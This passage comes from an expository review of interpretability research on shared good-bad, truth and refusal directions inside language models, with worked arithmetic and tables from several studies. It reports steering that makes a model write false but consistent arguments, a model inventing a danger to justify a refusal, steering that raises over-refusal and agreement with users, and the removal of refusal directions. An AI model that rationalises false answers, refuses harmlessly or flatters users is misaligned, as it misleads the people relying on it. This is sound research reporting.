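Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, make the strongest case for a common axis. They asked Qwen2.5-14B for its opinion of 175 value statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option". The model answered A for support or B for opposition in one version of the task, and gave a rating from 0 to 9 in the other.

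They looked for the axis with principal component analysis. The first principal component of a set of activations is the direction along which they vary most, which is the unit vector w that maximises

Var(x · w)

The component's share is this variance divided by the total variance in all directions. If each activation consisted of three uncorrelated numbers with variances of 5, 3 and 2, the first principal component would point along the first number's axis and have a share of 50 per cent.

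Lu and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the activations at the last token of the prompt for 134 statements that the model supported and opposed about equally often. At layer 28, the first component explained 26.3 per cent of the variance, and projections onto it correlated at 0.89 with the model's decisions. No other component's correlation reached 0.3.

Lu and colleagues then compared their original axis with two others, one for valence and one for simple truths. The model classified 80 words, such as "gain" and "loss", as positive or negative, and judged 100 claims about alphabetical order, such as "a comes before b", as right or wrong. They used the first principal component from each task as its axis. Projections of the word activations onto the valence axis and the original axis correlated at 0.964. The corresponding correlation for the alphabet claims was 0.995. They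 therefore call the original axis the valence-assent axis, where assent means accepting a claim.

Steering along the axis also changed the model's judgements of news headlines. The researchers scaled the steering strength so that −1 to 1 covered the range where it had a steady effect on the value statements. Raising the strength by 1 made the model about 73 percentage points more likely, on average, to call a headline positive. The effect appeared in all eight models tested, which came from the Qwen2.5, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families and had 3 to 72 billion parameters.

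### Arguments for false answers

The axis affected the model's reasoning as well as its answers. Lu and colleagues asked the model to explain its thinking before it answered, and steered it towards or away from the correct answer. When they steered it to accept that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, it wrote that "i" comes before "h" and answered accordingly. When asked a question about frogs and toads, it stressed their differences when steered one way and their shared classification when steered the other way.

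Moving the steering strength by 1 towards the false answer multiplied the odds of a false but consistent argument, relative to a sound one, by about 11 in the alphabet task (e^2.37) and 19 on factual questions (e^2.97). The researchers call this the subordination of reasoning. On factual questions, the same push also multiplied by about 15 the odds that the model would give correct reasons and then an answer that contradicted them. If steering had changed what the model represented as true, its reasons should have changed too. A push towards one answer explains these contradictions better. It can also explain the false arguments, since a model that is likely to answer "right" will tend to write text that leads to that answer, much as the model in the yoga example invented a danger to go with its refusal.

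### Good, true or just "yes"?

In all of these tasks, the favourable answer ("support", "positive", "right" or "yes") is also the affirmative one. An axis that represents only whether the model is about to answer affirmatively could therefore produce most of the results.

A control with neutral words rules out some simpler explanations. The model had to choose between two words in a context that gave no reason to prefer either. Steering strongly affected choices between words of opposite valence, but not between neutral words such as "apple" and "banana", so it does not disturb every choice. The researchers also varied the order of the words, so steering does not just favour the first option. But the words of opposite valence included "correct" and "incorrect", which are verdicts like "yes" and "no", so the control does not rule out an axis for "yes" rather than "good".

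A better control would use questions for which "yes" is the unfavourable answer, such as "Is this headline negative?" Steering towards "good" should then produce "no", while steering towards agreement should produce "yes". Lu and colleagues expect the axis to have little effect on a plain calculation such as 3 + 8, because it involves no verdict.

They also measured how well the axis predicted the model's own answers and the correct answers in the alphabet task. The last column of the table gives both AUROCs. The two columns before it compare the valence-assent axis with the valence and truth axes, first by the correlation between projections and then by the similarity of the axes themselves.

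| Model | Valence: projections / axes | Truth: projections / axes | AUROC: own answers / truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.991 / 0.617 | 0.999 / 0.804 | 0.999 / 0.719 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.992 / 0.684 | 0.989 / 0.660 | 0.986 / 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.964 / 0.556 | 0.995 / 0.640 | 1.000 / 0.990 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.861 / 0.473 | 0.994 / 0.526 | 0.978 / 0.961 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.950 / 0.595 | 0.988 / 0.606 | 0.938 / 0.999 |
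| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.985 / 0.555 | 0.741 / 0.382 | 0.969 / 0.748 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.873 / 0.327 | 0.947 / 0.521 | 1.000 / 0.887 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.993 / 0.677 | 0.950 / 0.511 | 1.000 / 0.706 |

In seven of the eight models, the axis predicted the model's own answers better than it predicted the truth. The Gemma model was right only 51 per cent of the time, so its answers often differed from the truth, and the axis followed the answers. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was right 92 per cent of the time, so its answers and the truth nearly coincided. The largest model was an exception. Its answers were 78 per cent accurate, but the axis separated true from false claims almost perfectly, so it carried correct information that the model did not always use. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) warns that probes for correct answers have the same problem and may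 be detecting the model's own judgement.

### Matching scores from different axes

The correlations of 0.964 and 0.995 are between projections onto the axes. The axes themselves were less alike, with similarities of only 0.556 and 0.640 in the same model. Different directions can give similar projections if they differ mainly where the activations hardly vary, as Ying and colleagues found with truth probes. For example, if activations contain two uncorrelated numbers with variances of 100 and 1, the directions (1, 0) and (0.64, 0.77) have a cosine of 0.64, but their projections correlate at 0.99. The projections could differ considerably in data where the second number varied more.

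A similarity of 0.64 is far above chance in a space with 5,120 dimensions. For comparison, two axes for the same value statements, one computed from A/B answers and the other from ratings, had a similarity of only 0.761. The truth axis therefore shares a substantial component with the valence-assent axis, but much of it lies in other directions.

The steering results don't show how much is shared, because steering along one axis also moves activations along any direction that overlaps with it. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) found vectors with cosines near zero that had comparable effects on behaviour, so similar effects don't require overlap. Lu and colleagues steered by adding the axis, which does not test whether the model normally relies on it.

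### The same parts judge morals and manners

An experiment that avoids questions with affirmative answers provides better evidence for shared evaluation. For *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in how good something is. Some pairs are moral, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Others concern prudence, etiquette, taste or the use of evidence, such as inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip. A third group describes things, such as a harvest after steady rain or severe drought. After five annotators checked the pairs, 227 remained. The researchers gave the model a phrase followed by "is" and compared the probabilities of 14 favourable words, such as "good", with those of 14 unfavourable ones.

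Researchers computed a direction from non-moral judgements of conduct and added it to the activations of 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. This raised every model's evaluation of moral, non-moral and descriptive phrases. Directions computed from moral pairs and from the non-moral judgements of conduct had cosine similarities of 0.72 to 0.94. The researchers had not asked the models to agree with anything, so this shared direction is not merely a direction for "yes".

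Liga and colleagues also tested what the models rely on by removing the output of ten attention heads per model, chosen for their effect on moral answers. When the prompt did not include the word "morally", this typically reduced the models' preference for the better phrase by 18 per cent for moral pairs and 21 per cent for the other judgements of conduct. If these heads were specific to morality, the drop should have been larger for moral pairs.

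Part of this shared machinery may help produce words such as "good" and "wrong". When the models chose between "Option A" and "Option B", with no evaluative words in the prompt or the answer, removing the heads still reduced the preference by 24 per cent for moral pairs and 21 per cent for the others. But the reduction was larger than with every random set of heads in only six or seven of the 14 models.

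The models also represent which standard applies. When asked what a phrase "is a matter of", they favoured the annotators' standard for 81 to 92 per cent of prompts. In seven of eight smaller models, removing a direction for moral words weakened moral judgements by 2 to 11 per cent and affected the other judgements less or not at all. This combination of a mostly shared good-bad verdict and separate standards resembles the "commit-then-specify" pattern that Son and colleagues found in refusals.

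This helps explain why Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found much less overlap in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, which computed directions for six areas of morality, including care, fairness and loyalty, in base OLMo models. The average cosine between these directions was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a set of non-moral concepts. Each direction contrasts moral sentences with neutral ones, so it represents what a sentence is about rather than whether the conduct in it is good. Reblitz-Richardson leaves open the possibility that the part the directions share also reflects emotional tone.

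### When moral value affects grammar and prices

A model that judges different kinds of value on one shared scale can make mistakes when a task concerns only one of them, such as rating the grammar of a well-formed sentence about a terrible act. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether models keep moral, grammatical and economic value separate. They wrote 17 sentences about actions that ranged from very immoral to very moral, then made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. In a second set of 68 sentences, they kept the actions and added an irrelevant object, such as a watch, at one of four price levels. Morality therefore varied independently of grammar in the first set and of price in the second.

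People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost uncorrelated (0.05), but many models conflated the two. For example, on a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B gave a grammar score of −3.77 to a well-formed sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop and 9.29 to a sentence about paying for clean water projects.

The table shows how strongly the grammar and price ratings of eight models correlated with human ratings of morality. The last column shows how well the price ratings tracked actual prices, on a logarithmic scale.

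| Model | Grammar ratings and morality | Price ratings and morality | Price ratings and actual price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.68 |

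Grammar ratings from the two closed models, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and from the open model Qwen3 32B depended on morality about as little as people's did. Model size did not predict how much grammar ratings depended on morality, but models from the same family tended to be similar. Price ratings depended on morality in more of the models, including the closed ones, and did so least in Gemma 3 27B.

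The price results are harder to interpret than the grammar results. The models rated the economic value of each whole sentence, so a model might reasonably have considered the value of donating a kidney or the cost of selling fake medicine, as well as the price of the watch. The price results also lack a matching human baseline, because Cho and colleagues compared the models with retail prices and not with people's answers to the same question.

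The influence ran mainly from morality to grammar and price. Moral ratings correlated at 0.91 to 0.99 with human moral ratings and hardly at all with grammar or price. If all three judgements were simply based on the same good–bad axis, bad grammar should have lowered moral ratings too.

The models' activations showed a similar asymmetry, but the relation between the directions changed from layer to layer. In Qwen2.5 7B, projections of the sentences onto the moral and economic directions correlated at 0.37 in layer 9 and −0.80 in layer 17. Sentences that scored as morally better therefore tended to score as more economically valuable in layer 9 but less valuable in layer 17, which would not happen if both directions reflected one axis with the same meaning throughout the model.

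### Foundation or interference?

If other evaluations depend on the moral direction, disrupting it should make them worse. Cho and colleagues used what they call double ablation, which reverses the projection onto a direction instead of removing it:

x′ = x − 2(x · r̂) r̂

In Qwen2.5 7B, reversing the moral direction in the middle layers lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and human norms from 0.92 to 0.68. But its grammar ratings became more accurate, and the correlation between its price ratings and actual prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, depending on the layer. Grammar and price ratings also improved in a Gemma and a Mistral model. So moral information interfered with the models' judgements of grammar and price.

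Ordinary ablation was less reliable, perhaps because the model represents moral value in more than one place. Suppose a virtuous sentence adds 1 point to a grammar rating through the moral direction and another point through a second copy of the same information. Ablation removes only the first point. Reversal turns the first point into −1, which cancels the second. The improvement would then come from one error offsetting another, so it would not show that all the moral information passes through one direction.

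Shared evaluation may still be useful for comparing different kinds of value, as when someone choosing between a cheap shirt and a fairly made one weighs price against ethics. Lu and colleagues draw a similar comparison with the theory that the human brain converts different rewards into a "common currency". Cho and colleagues' tasks could not show this use, because they asked for one kind of value at a time and any influence from another kind counted as an error. A more informative test would reverse the moral direction while a model makes trade-offs. If its choices became inconsistent, that would be evidence that it relies on the shared scale.

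### Refusal and truthfulness

Refusal has no obvious place on a good-bad axis, because declining a harmful request is good conduct, but the request is bad and the answer is "no". The best-known link between refusal and truth is that removing the refusal direction lowers scores on TruthfulQA, a test about popular misconceptions.

Wollschläger and colleagues measured this effect in seven models. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the difference in means lowered the score from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing a direction they had optimised to spare harmless requests lowered it only to 56.7. Across all seven models, the score fell by 3.0 to 8.3 points with the difference in means and by 1.8 to 4.4 with the optimised direction. Much of the loss therefore comes from other information mixed into the difference in means, and can be avoided while still removing refusal. Some of the remaining loss may occur because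 a good answer to a question based on a myth often has to reject the question's premise, which is a little like refusing.

In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) steered a Llama 3 model towards truthful answers. Its TruthfulQA accuracy rose, but it refused fewer harmful requests. One shared axis cannot easily explain this result, because if removing the axis lowers both refusal and truthfulness, steering along it to increase truthfulness should also increase refusal. The two studies used different directions, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but together they suggest that refusal and truthfulness interact but are not two measures of one quantity. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the trade-off to attention heads that contribute to both refusals and false answers.

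Refusal and correctness can also be separate when a model answers factual questions. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports a probe that predicted whether Llama 3.2 3B would answer correctly. The probe beat the best prediction from the prompt's text by 25 percentage points on one set of questions. Excluding the questions that the model declined reduced this advantage only to 21 points, so most of it did not depend on refusal. In Qwen3, the signal seemed to be mainly about refusal, but that model declined too few questions for a firm comparison.

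### Do refusals just use gloomy words?

Valence could influence refusal without any judgement of harm if refusals contain more negative words than helpful answers do. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) propose this explanation, which they call lexical mediation, in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*. They computed a valence direction and an arousal direction from vectors for 27 emotions, then steered a Llama 3.1 model along each.

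Arousal had a more consistent effect than valence, which gives little support to the idea that refusal depends on a good–bad axis. The model normally refused 86.5 per cent of a set of harmful requests. Moderately lower arousal raised this to 93.5 per cent, and moderately higher arousal reduced it to 59.5 per cent. Negative valence raised refusals from 8 to 55 per cent on a test of excessive caution, but the effects of valence on other tests were less consistent. Higher arousal also made the model agree with users' opinions more often.

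The lexical explanation starts from how a model chooses words. It gives each possible next word a score by taking the dot product of the final activation x with a vector u for that word. If steering adds αr̂ to x, the score changes by

α (r̂ · u)

Words whose vectors point along the steering direction therefore become more likely. Sun and colleagues found 21 tokens that mark either refusals or helpful answers. For example, 77 per cent of the model's refusals began with "I can't", while none of its helpful answers did. The vectors for refusal words lay further towards negative valence and low arousal than those for compliance words such as "Here". The paper's figures are inconsistent about which difference is larger. The two groups' average positions differ about three times as much in valence as in arousal, but the reported angle between them implies a difference mainly in arousal.

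To test whether these words matter, the researchers fixed the scores of the 21 tokens at their values for the first word of the answer. This cut refusals from 86.5 to 26 per cent, while fixing 21 random tokens had no effect. Refusal in this model therefore depends heavily on a few words. It is less clear that steering works only through those words. Steering towards slightly lower arousal raised refusals from 86.5 to 90 per cent with normal scores, and from 26 to 44 per cent with fixed scores. The fixed scores may already have included some of the steering effect, so this comparison can't isolate other routes. Sun and colleagues accept that steering may also affect earlier stages of the model's processing.

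A more direct test would be to train a model to decline harmful requests with cheerful phrases and then steer it towards positive valence. If valence affects refusal only through wording, the steering should make refusals more common.

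## Why do such directions form, and are they unique?

A truth direction forms while a language model learns to predict text. One explanation is that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, so a model predicts better if it keeps track of how reliable a text has been so far. If so, the direction starts as a summary of which statements occur together. Other directions may have the same effects, because very different changes to a model's activations can change its output in the same way.

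Part of the explanation applies to any concept. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) analysed a simplified model of text in which hidden concepts influence the next word. They showed that training a model to predict the next token, using the usual method of adjusting its parameters in small steps, favours linear representations of those concepts. This suggests why a concept that helps prediction would become a direction, but not why truth would help predict text that contains many errors.

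### Why truth helps prediction

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes an answer called the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore give the second a higher probability.

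As evidence, they used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked events as certainly true or certainly false. Only 2.1 per cent of the events were false, so two events picked at random would both be false 0.044 per cent of the time. For pairs from the same article, the figure was 0.090 per cent, about twice as high. This support is only indirect, because such labels normally record whether an article presents an event as having happened. A "false" event may therefore be one that the article correctly says did not happen.

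The researchers then built artificial data in which the hypothesis holds by design. Each example has a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "France's capital, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, the generator picks both at random. A model that has memorised the facts can check the first pair and use the result to predict the second attribute. If there are very many possible attributes, this improves its prediction by

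benefit = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

The benefit is 1 bit when half of the examples are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99 per cent are true.

### How one layer can detect a mismatch

The simplest model that Ravfogel and colleagues studied has a single attention step, which averages information from the tokens so far, followed by normalisation, which divides the resulting vector by its length. After training, each token contributes its partner and subtracts itself. In simplified form, with each name standing for a separate perpendicular unit vector, the contributions are:

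France: Paris − France

Paris: France − Paris

Rome: Italy − Rome

The contributions cancel for the true pair "France, Paris", but for the false pair "France, Rome" they leave Paris − France + Italy − Rome. Averaging over the two tokens halves this remainder, giving it length 1.

The full vector also contains a unit vector for the current token and another for its position, so its length is √2 after a true pair and √3 after a false one. Normalisation divides the vector by this length, which leaves the position part at 1/√2 (0.71) after a true pair and 1/√3 (0.58) after a false one. A probe that reads only the direction of the position part can therefore separate the two. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without normalisation, no linear probe could separate true from false pairs at this point in their model.

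Normalisation also adjusts the model's confidence. It leaves a larger score for the memorised answer to the next question after a true pair than after a false one. The scores are closer together after a false pair, so the prediction is less certain.

### Memorising first, separating later

In a version with all parameters trained, the model learned facts about 512 subjects from data that were 99 per cent true. It memorised these facts within 1,000 batches. The second attribute was random after a false first pair, but at that stage the model still predicted the correct one with near certainty. After about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, a linear probe suddenly became able to separate true from false sequences, and at about the same time the model became less confident after false pairs.

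This delay makes sense because the model gains little from tracking truth when false examples are rare. Raising the share of true examples delayed the separation further. The separation still appeared when 99.9 per cent of examples were true, but not when all of them were.

Ravfogel and colleagues saw the same two phases in small transformers with two to nine layers, trained on ordinary sentences about facts such as where people work. They had again paired true sentences with true ones and false with false, so the experiment shows that co-occurrence can produce a truth direction, but not that natural text contains enough of it to do so.

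The first evidence from ordinary pretrained models came from Llama 3 8B. The correct answer in a factual sentence was 4.55 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the difference in means between true and false statements tended to make the correct answer more likely again. Both results fit the hypothesis, though a model that simply continued a pattern of wrong answers would also become less accurate after false sentences.

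They also tested saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from different points in its training. In the table, the probe predicts whether the preceding statements are true, and the last column shows how much the entropy (uncertainty) of the model's next prediction increases when those statements are false.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUROC | Extra entropy after false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
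| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 5,000 | 43.5% | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 60,000 | 77.2% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 | 0.52 |

The phases overlap much more in Pythia than in the small models. Most of the rise in AUROC came while the model was still learning facts quickly, perhaps because new facts kept appearing in its training data. The researchers also found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where the separation builds up gradually over many layers. These results are stronger evidence for the general idea that tracking truth helps prediction than for the particular mechanism in the one-layer model. Ravfogel and colleagues present that mechanism as one of several ways the separation could form.

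### Truth as what fits together

In the artificial data, the "true" attribute is the one that occurs most often with a subject. If most training texts gave Rome as the capital of France, the same process would produce a direction that classed this claim as true. The direction thus begins as a record of which statements go together, as the relational reading would predict, but it can then affect predictions about unrelated facts. In the one-layer model, a mismatch about France changes the model's confidence about Churchill.

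The randomness of the false attributes also matters, because it keeps them from forming a rival set of beliefs. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) studied what happens when falsehoods do form such a set. Krestnikov trained small models on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, then compared the probability of the correct solution with that of all the errors the generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution a 50 per cent share.

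With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution a 59.0 per cent share, while smaller models showed no preference for it. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the share was 48.8 per cent. The preference for correct solutions did persist against one false rule of a different design, so making errors consistent does not always remove it. Krestnikov measured only the models' predictions, not their activations. But if truth directions form in a similar way, a community of writers who repeat the same falsehoods could lead a model to represent two sources with different beliefs, instead of one division between true and false.

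### Two perpendicular pushes with one effect

Even if training produces a clear truth direction, steering experiments may not be able to identify it. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a short argument for this. Let J be the table of numbers (the Jacobian) that gives how much each output changes when each number in an activation changes slightly. A small push v then changes the outputs by about Jv. If another vector n has no effect on the outputs, so that Jn = 0, then

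J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

An experimenter who sees only the outputs cannot tell v from v + n.

Suppose an activation has three numbers, and J = (1, 1, 0) for the one output we measure. The output then rises by the sum of the changes to the first two numbers and doesn't depend on the third. The pushes (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are perpendicular, yet each raises the output by 1. Their difference, (−1, 1, 0), has no effect on the output. Neither does (0, 0, 1), so the push (1, 0, 5) also raises the output by 1.

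The push (0.5, 0.5, 0) also raises the output by 1, but it is more efficient because its length is only 0.71. The gap can be much larger in a real model. A space of 4,096 dimensions can have 4,096 perpendicular directions that all affect a given output equally, but each needs a push 64 times as long as the most efficient direction needs for the same effect. The length of the push is therefore a clue to which direction matters most, although lengths depend on the choice of coordinates.

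### How far the argument reaches

The argument relies on a local approximation. Later layers are not linear, so two pushes that have the same effect when small may have different effects when large, and steering often uses large pushes.

J also changes from prompt to prompt, which narrows the set of possible directions. If a second prompt has J = (1, 0, 1), the push (1, 0, 0) raises the output by 1 on both prompts, while (0, 1, 0) raises it only on the first. The push (0, 1, 1) still matches (1, 0, 0) on both. A third prompt with J = (0, 0, 1) distinguishes these two and removes the remaining ambiguity. Venkatesh and Kurapath reply that more prompts do not help if some directions have no effect on the output for any prompt. They are right, but they have not shown how many such directions real models have.

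Measuring more of the output also narrows the choice of direction. A model's vocabulary usually has many more tokens than an activation has numbers, so there may be no push that leaves every token's score exactly unchanged. Many more pushes will have the same effect on one broad behaviour, such as whether the model refuses, but change the wording or the stated reason.

Intermediate layers provide further constraints. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, define a behavioural null-space as the set of changes to an activation that leave the final output the same. They point out that such changes can be harmless to a claim about the output but still undermine a claim about an intermediate layer, because that layer's activations may have changed.

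### What the steering experiments found

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their argument on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. For each of five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness), they computed a difference in means from 50 pairs of prompts. They then compared steering with this vector, v, to steering with v plus a random perpendicular vector. Separate classifiers scored how strongly the resulting texts showed the trait.

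They report the differences as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treat values below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the average d was about 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. This shows that adding a random vector usually does not disrupt steering. But v is present in both conditions, so the test does not show that a perpendicular vector can have the same effect by itself, as one does in the example with J = (1, 1, 0).

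A second experiment comes closer to this. The researchers compared v with the direction along which the activations varied most. The cosines between these two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the texts steered with them differed by no more than 0.25 in Cohen's d. For Llama, two sentiment vectors with a cosine of −0.54 produced texts that differed by 0.19. The two vectors may have had the same effect, but the result would be similar if neither had changed the sentiment. Ruling that out requires also comparing each vector's texts with unsteered text.

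Other results count against a broad claim of equivalence. In a test with different topics and genres, Cohen's d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which the researchers attribute to noisy classifiers. Adding a perpendicular vector also changed the models' next-token scores considerably, even if the classifier did not detect a change in sentiment. In Qwen, steering towards a sentiment moved these scores by a distance of 67.6, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by another 62.8.

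Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that the perpendicular addition moved the scores only 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as replacing v with a random vector. Geometry explains much of this difference. Adding a perpendicular vector of length L moves the activation by L, while replacing v with a nearly perpendicular vector of the same length moves it by √2 L. The expected ratio is therefore about 0.71, which is close to all the values for Qwen. The lower values for Llama suggest some further difference.

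Venkatesh and Kurapath's estimate of how many directions have no effect is also indirect. They found that middle-layer activations varied noticeably along only 59 of 4,096 dimensions in Llama and 127 of 2,048 in Qwen. However, this measures where activations normally vary, not which changes affect the output, and they acknowledge that they did not verify a connection between the two. Their mathematical argument is sound within its limits, but the refusal cones are better experimental evidence that quite different directions can control the same behaviour.

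### Directions that work but that the model does not use

A model does not necessarily use every direction that works. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how patching can create an effect that the model does not normally produce. Suppose an activation is (1, 0) for positive texts and (−1, 0) for negative ones, and later layers use only the second number. The first number encodes sentiment but has no effect on the output, while the second could affect the output but is always 0.

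If we copy the whole activation from a positive text into a negative one, the second number stays at 0 and the output does not change. But if we patch only the projection onto the direction (0.71, 0.71), the activation becomes

(−1, 0) + 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, so the output changes. The experimenter has combined a number that tracks sentiment but doesn't affect the output with one that can affect the output but normally doesn't vary. As a result, the model appears to use this direction for sentiment even though it normally doesn't. Makelov and colleagues found such a case in a real model and argue that patching the residual stream is less prone to this illusion than patching inside an MLP.

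In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) use the comparison with the whole activation as a general check. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching all of it. If one part has a larger effect than the whole, the other parts together must shift the output in the opposite direction. They trained directions with distributed alignment search, which flipped the most film-review answers in Tigges and colleagues' experiments.

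At the last activation before the output, the learned direction had a larger effect than the whole activation in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model. Its effect was typically 1.64 to 3.00 times that of the whole activation, depending on the model. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the whole activation's effect, the typical error was only 3 per cent. Most of the excess therefore came from training the directions to maximise their effect.

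In a small Qwen model processing a film review, copying the whole activation at the verb in layer 10 produced 9 per cent of the effect of switching the entire review, while using a learned direction at the same place produced 86 per cent. A direction that has a stronger effect on the answer is therefore not necessarily closer to the model's own representation of sentiment.

### Could a subspace be foundational?

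If several pushes have the same effect, successful steering with one of them doesn't show that it is the foundation of a model's evaluations. But the foundation might still be a single quantity that later layers compute from the activation. With J = (1, 1, 0), many different pushes raise the output, all by raising the sum of the activation's first two coordinates. Other judgements could depend on that sum too, even though no unique vector changes it. Researchers could test this by holding the sum fixed while changing the activation in other ways. If the judgements stayed the same across many prompts, but changed when the sum changed, that would be good evidence for one foundational quantity.

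Different prompts may instead depend on different sums, as in the example where J changed from (1, 1, 0) to (1, 0, 1). No single direction would then be enough, but a subspace containing both directions could be. Ying and colleagues found both general and domain-specific truth directions, which gives this possibility some support.

A claim about a subspace is easier to satisfy, however, and becomes trivial if the subspace is too large. Removing a layer's full activation space would disrupt every judgement, because it would remove all the information in the layer's activations. A foundational subspace would have to be small and affect many judgements on new kinds of text, much more than other subspaces of the same size do. The moral subspace that Reblitz-Richardson tested is a possible candidate in Llama, but a poor one in OLMo, where it accounted for only a small part of the effect on refusal.

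Even a successful subspace would not come with a natural "good–bad" axis. Any set of perpendicular axes that spans the subspace can describe it, so singling out one axis as "good–bad" needs separate evidence. The positions of the representations relative to one another do not depend on the choice of axes, so a foundational subspace is closer to a relational structure than to a single scale.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained their small transformers on one kind of fact at a time and left generalisation between kinds to future work. Their account suggests that a follow-up could test when such a subspace forms by mixing several kinds, so that the truth of a statement about geography predicts the truth of one about history but not of one about medicine. If co-occurrence shapes the directions, geography and history should come to share a direction separate from the one for medicine.

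## Do the same directions appear in different model families?

Researchers have found directions for refusal, truth and sentiment in many models, but "the same direction" can mean three things. It can mean that the same method finds a working direction in each model separately, and the evidence for this is strong. It can also mean that the directions occupy matching positions relative to each model's other representations, which is true of most of the model families that researchers have compared. Or it can mean that a direction computed in one model works in another. Transferred directions usually do work, but less well than the second model's own, especially for steering.

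The easiest similarity to show is that the same recipe works in different families. Arditi and colleagues used one procedure to find refusal directions in five families, and Lu and colleagues found their valence-assent axis in eight models from four families. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) applied one recipe to 1,036 contrasts, such as pursuing a goal honestly versus exploiting the reward system. Two AI models wrote 1,000 matched stories for each side of each contrast, and the researchers computed the difference in means in Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. When they used these vectors to search real chats and web text, an AI judge confirmed at least one example of every contrast for every model. Steering also worked in all three families.

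Finding a direction with the same method in almost every model is weak evidence that the models resemble each other, because almost any contrast yields a difference in means. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) offers slightly stronger evidence by comparing which words a direction favours. In three small models from different families, a direction for uncertainty favoured words such as "Unfortunately" and "Sorry" over "Paris" and "Tokyo". The steering strength still had to be recalibrated for each model.

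### Relative coordinates

Raw vectors from two models are not directly comparable. They often differ in length. Llama 3.1 8B uses 4,096 numbers per token, while Gemma 2 9B uses 3,584. Qwen2.5 7B also uses 3,584, but its first number doesn't correspond to Gemma's first number, and the same is true of the rest.

Suppose model A has two numbers per activation, and model B is a copy of A with every activation rotated by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x). B's later layers compensate for the rotation, so both models give identical outputs. The table shows a sentiment direction and the activations of two reference texts in each model.

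| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| First reference text | (3, 4) | (−4, 3) |
| Second reference text | (4, −3) | (3, 4) |
| Cosine of direction and first text | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Cosine of direction and second text | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The two directions have identical cosines with the reference texts, (0.6, 0.8), although the cosine between the raw directions is 0. Comparing the raw directions would therefore miss what they have in common. The shared values are the direction's relative coordinates, which describe it by its relations to texts that both models can process.

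Relative coordinates also allow a direction to move between models. If we scale B's two reference activations to length 1 and add them up in the proportions 0.6 and 0.8, we get

0.6 × (−0.8, 0.6) + 0.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0, 1)

This is B's sentiment direction, and we found it without showing B any labelled examples of sentiment. The result is exact here because the two reference activations are perpendicular. Real reference texts overlap in what they represent, so the reconstruction is only approximate.

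### Five families and 300 reference prompts

Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, used this method to compare Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Mistral, Phi-4 and Gemma 2 models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Their 300 reference prompts came from 15 standard test sets. For each model, they computed a difference in means v for each of ten contrasts and converted it into 300 relative coordinates:

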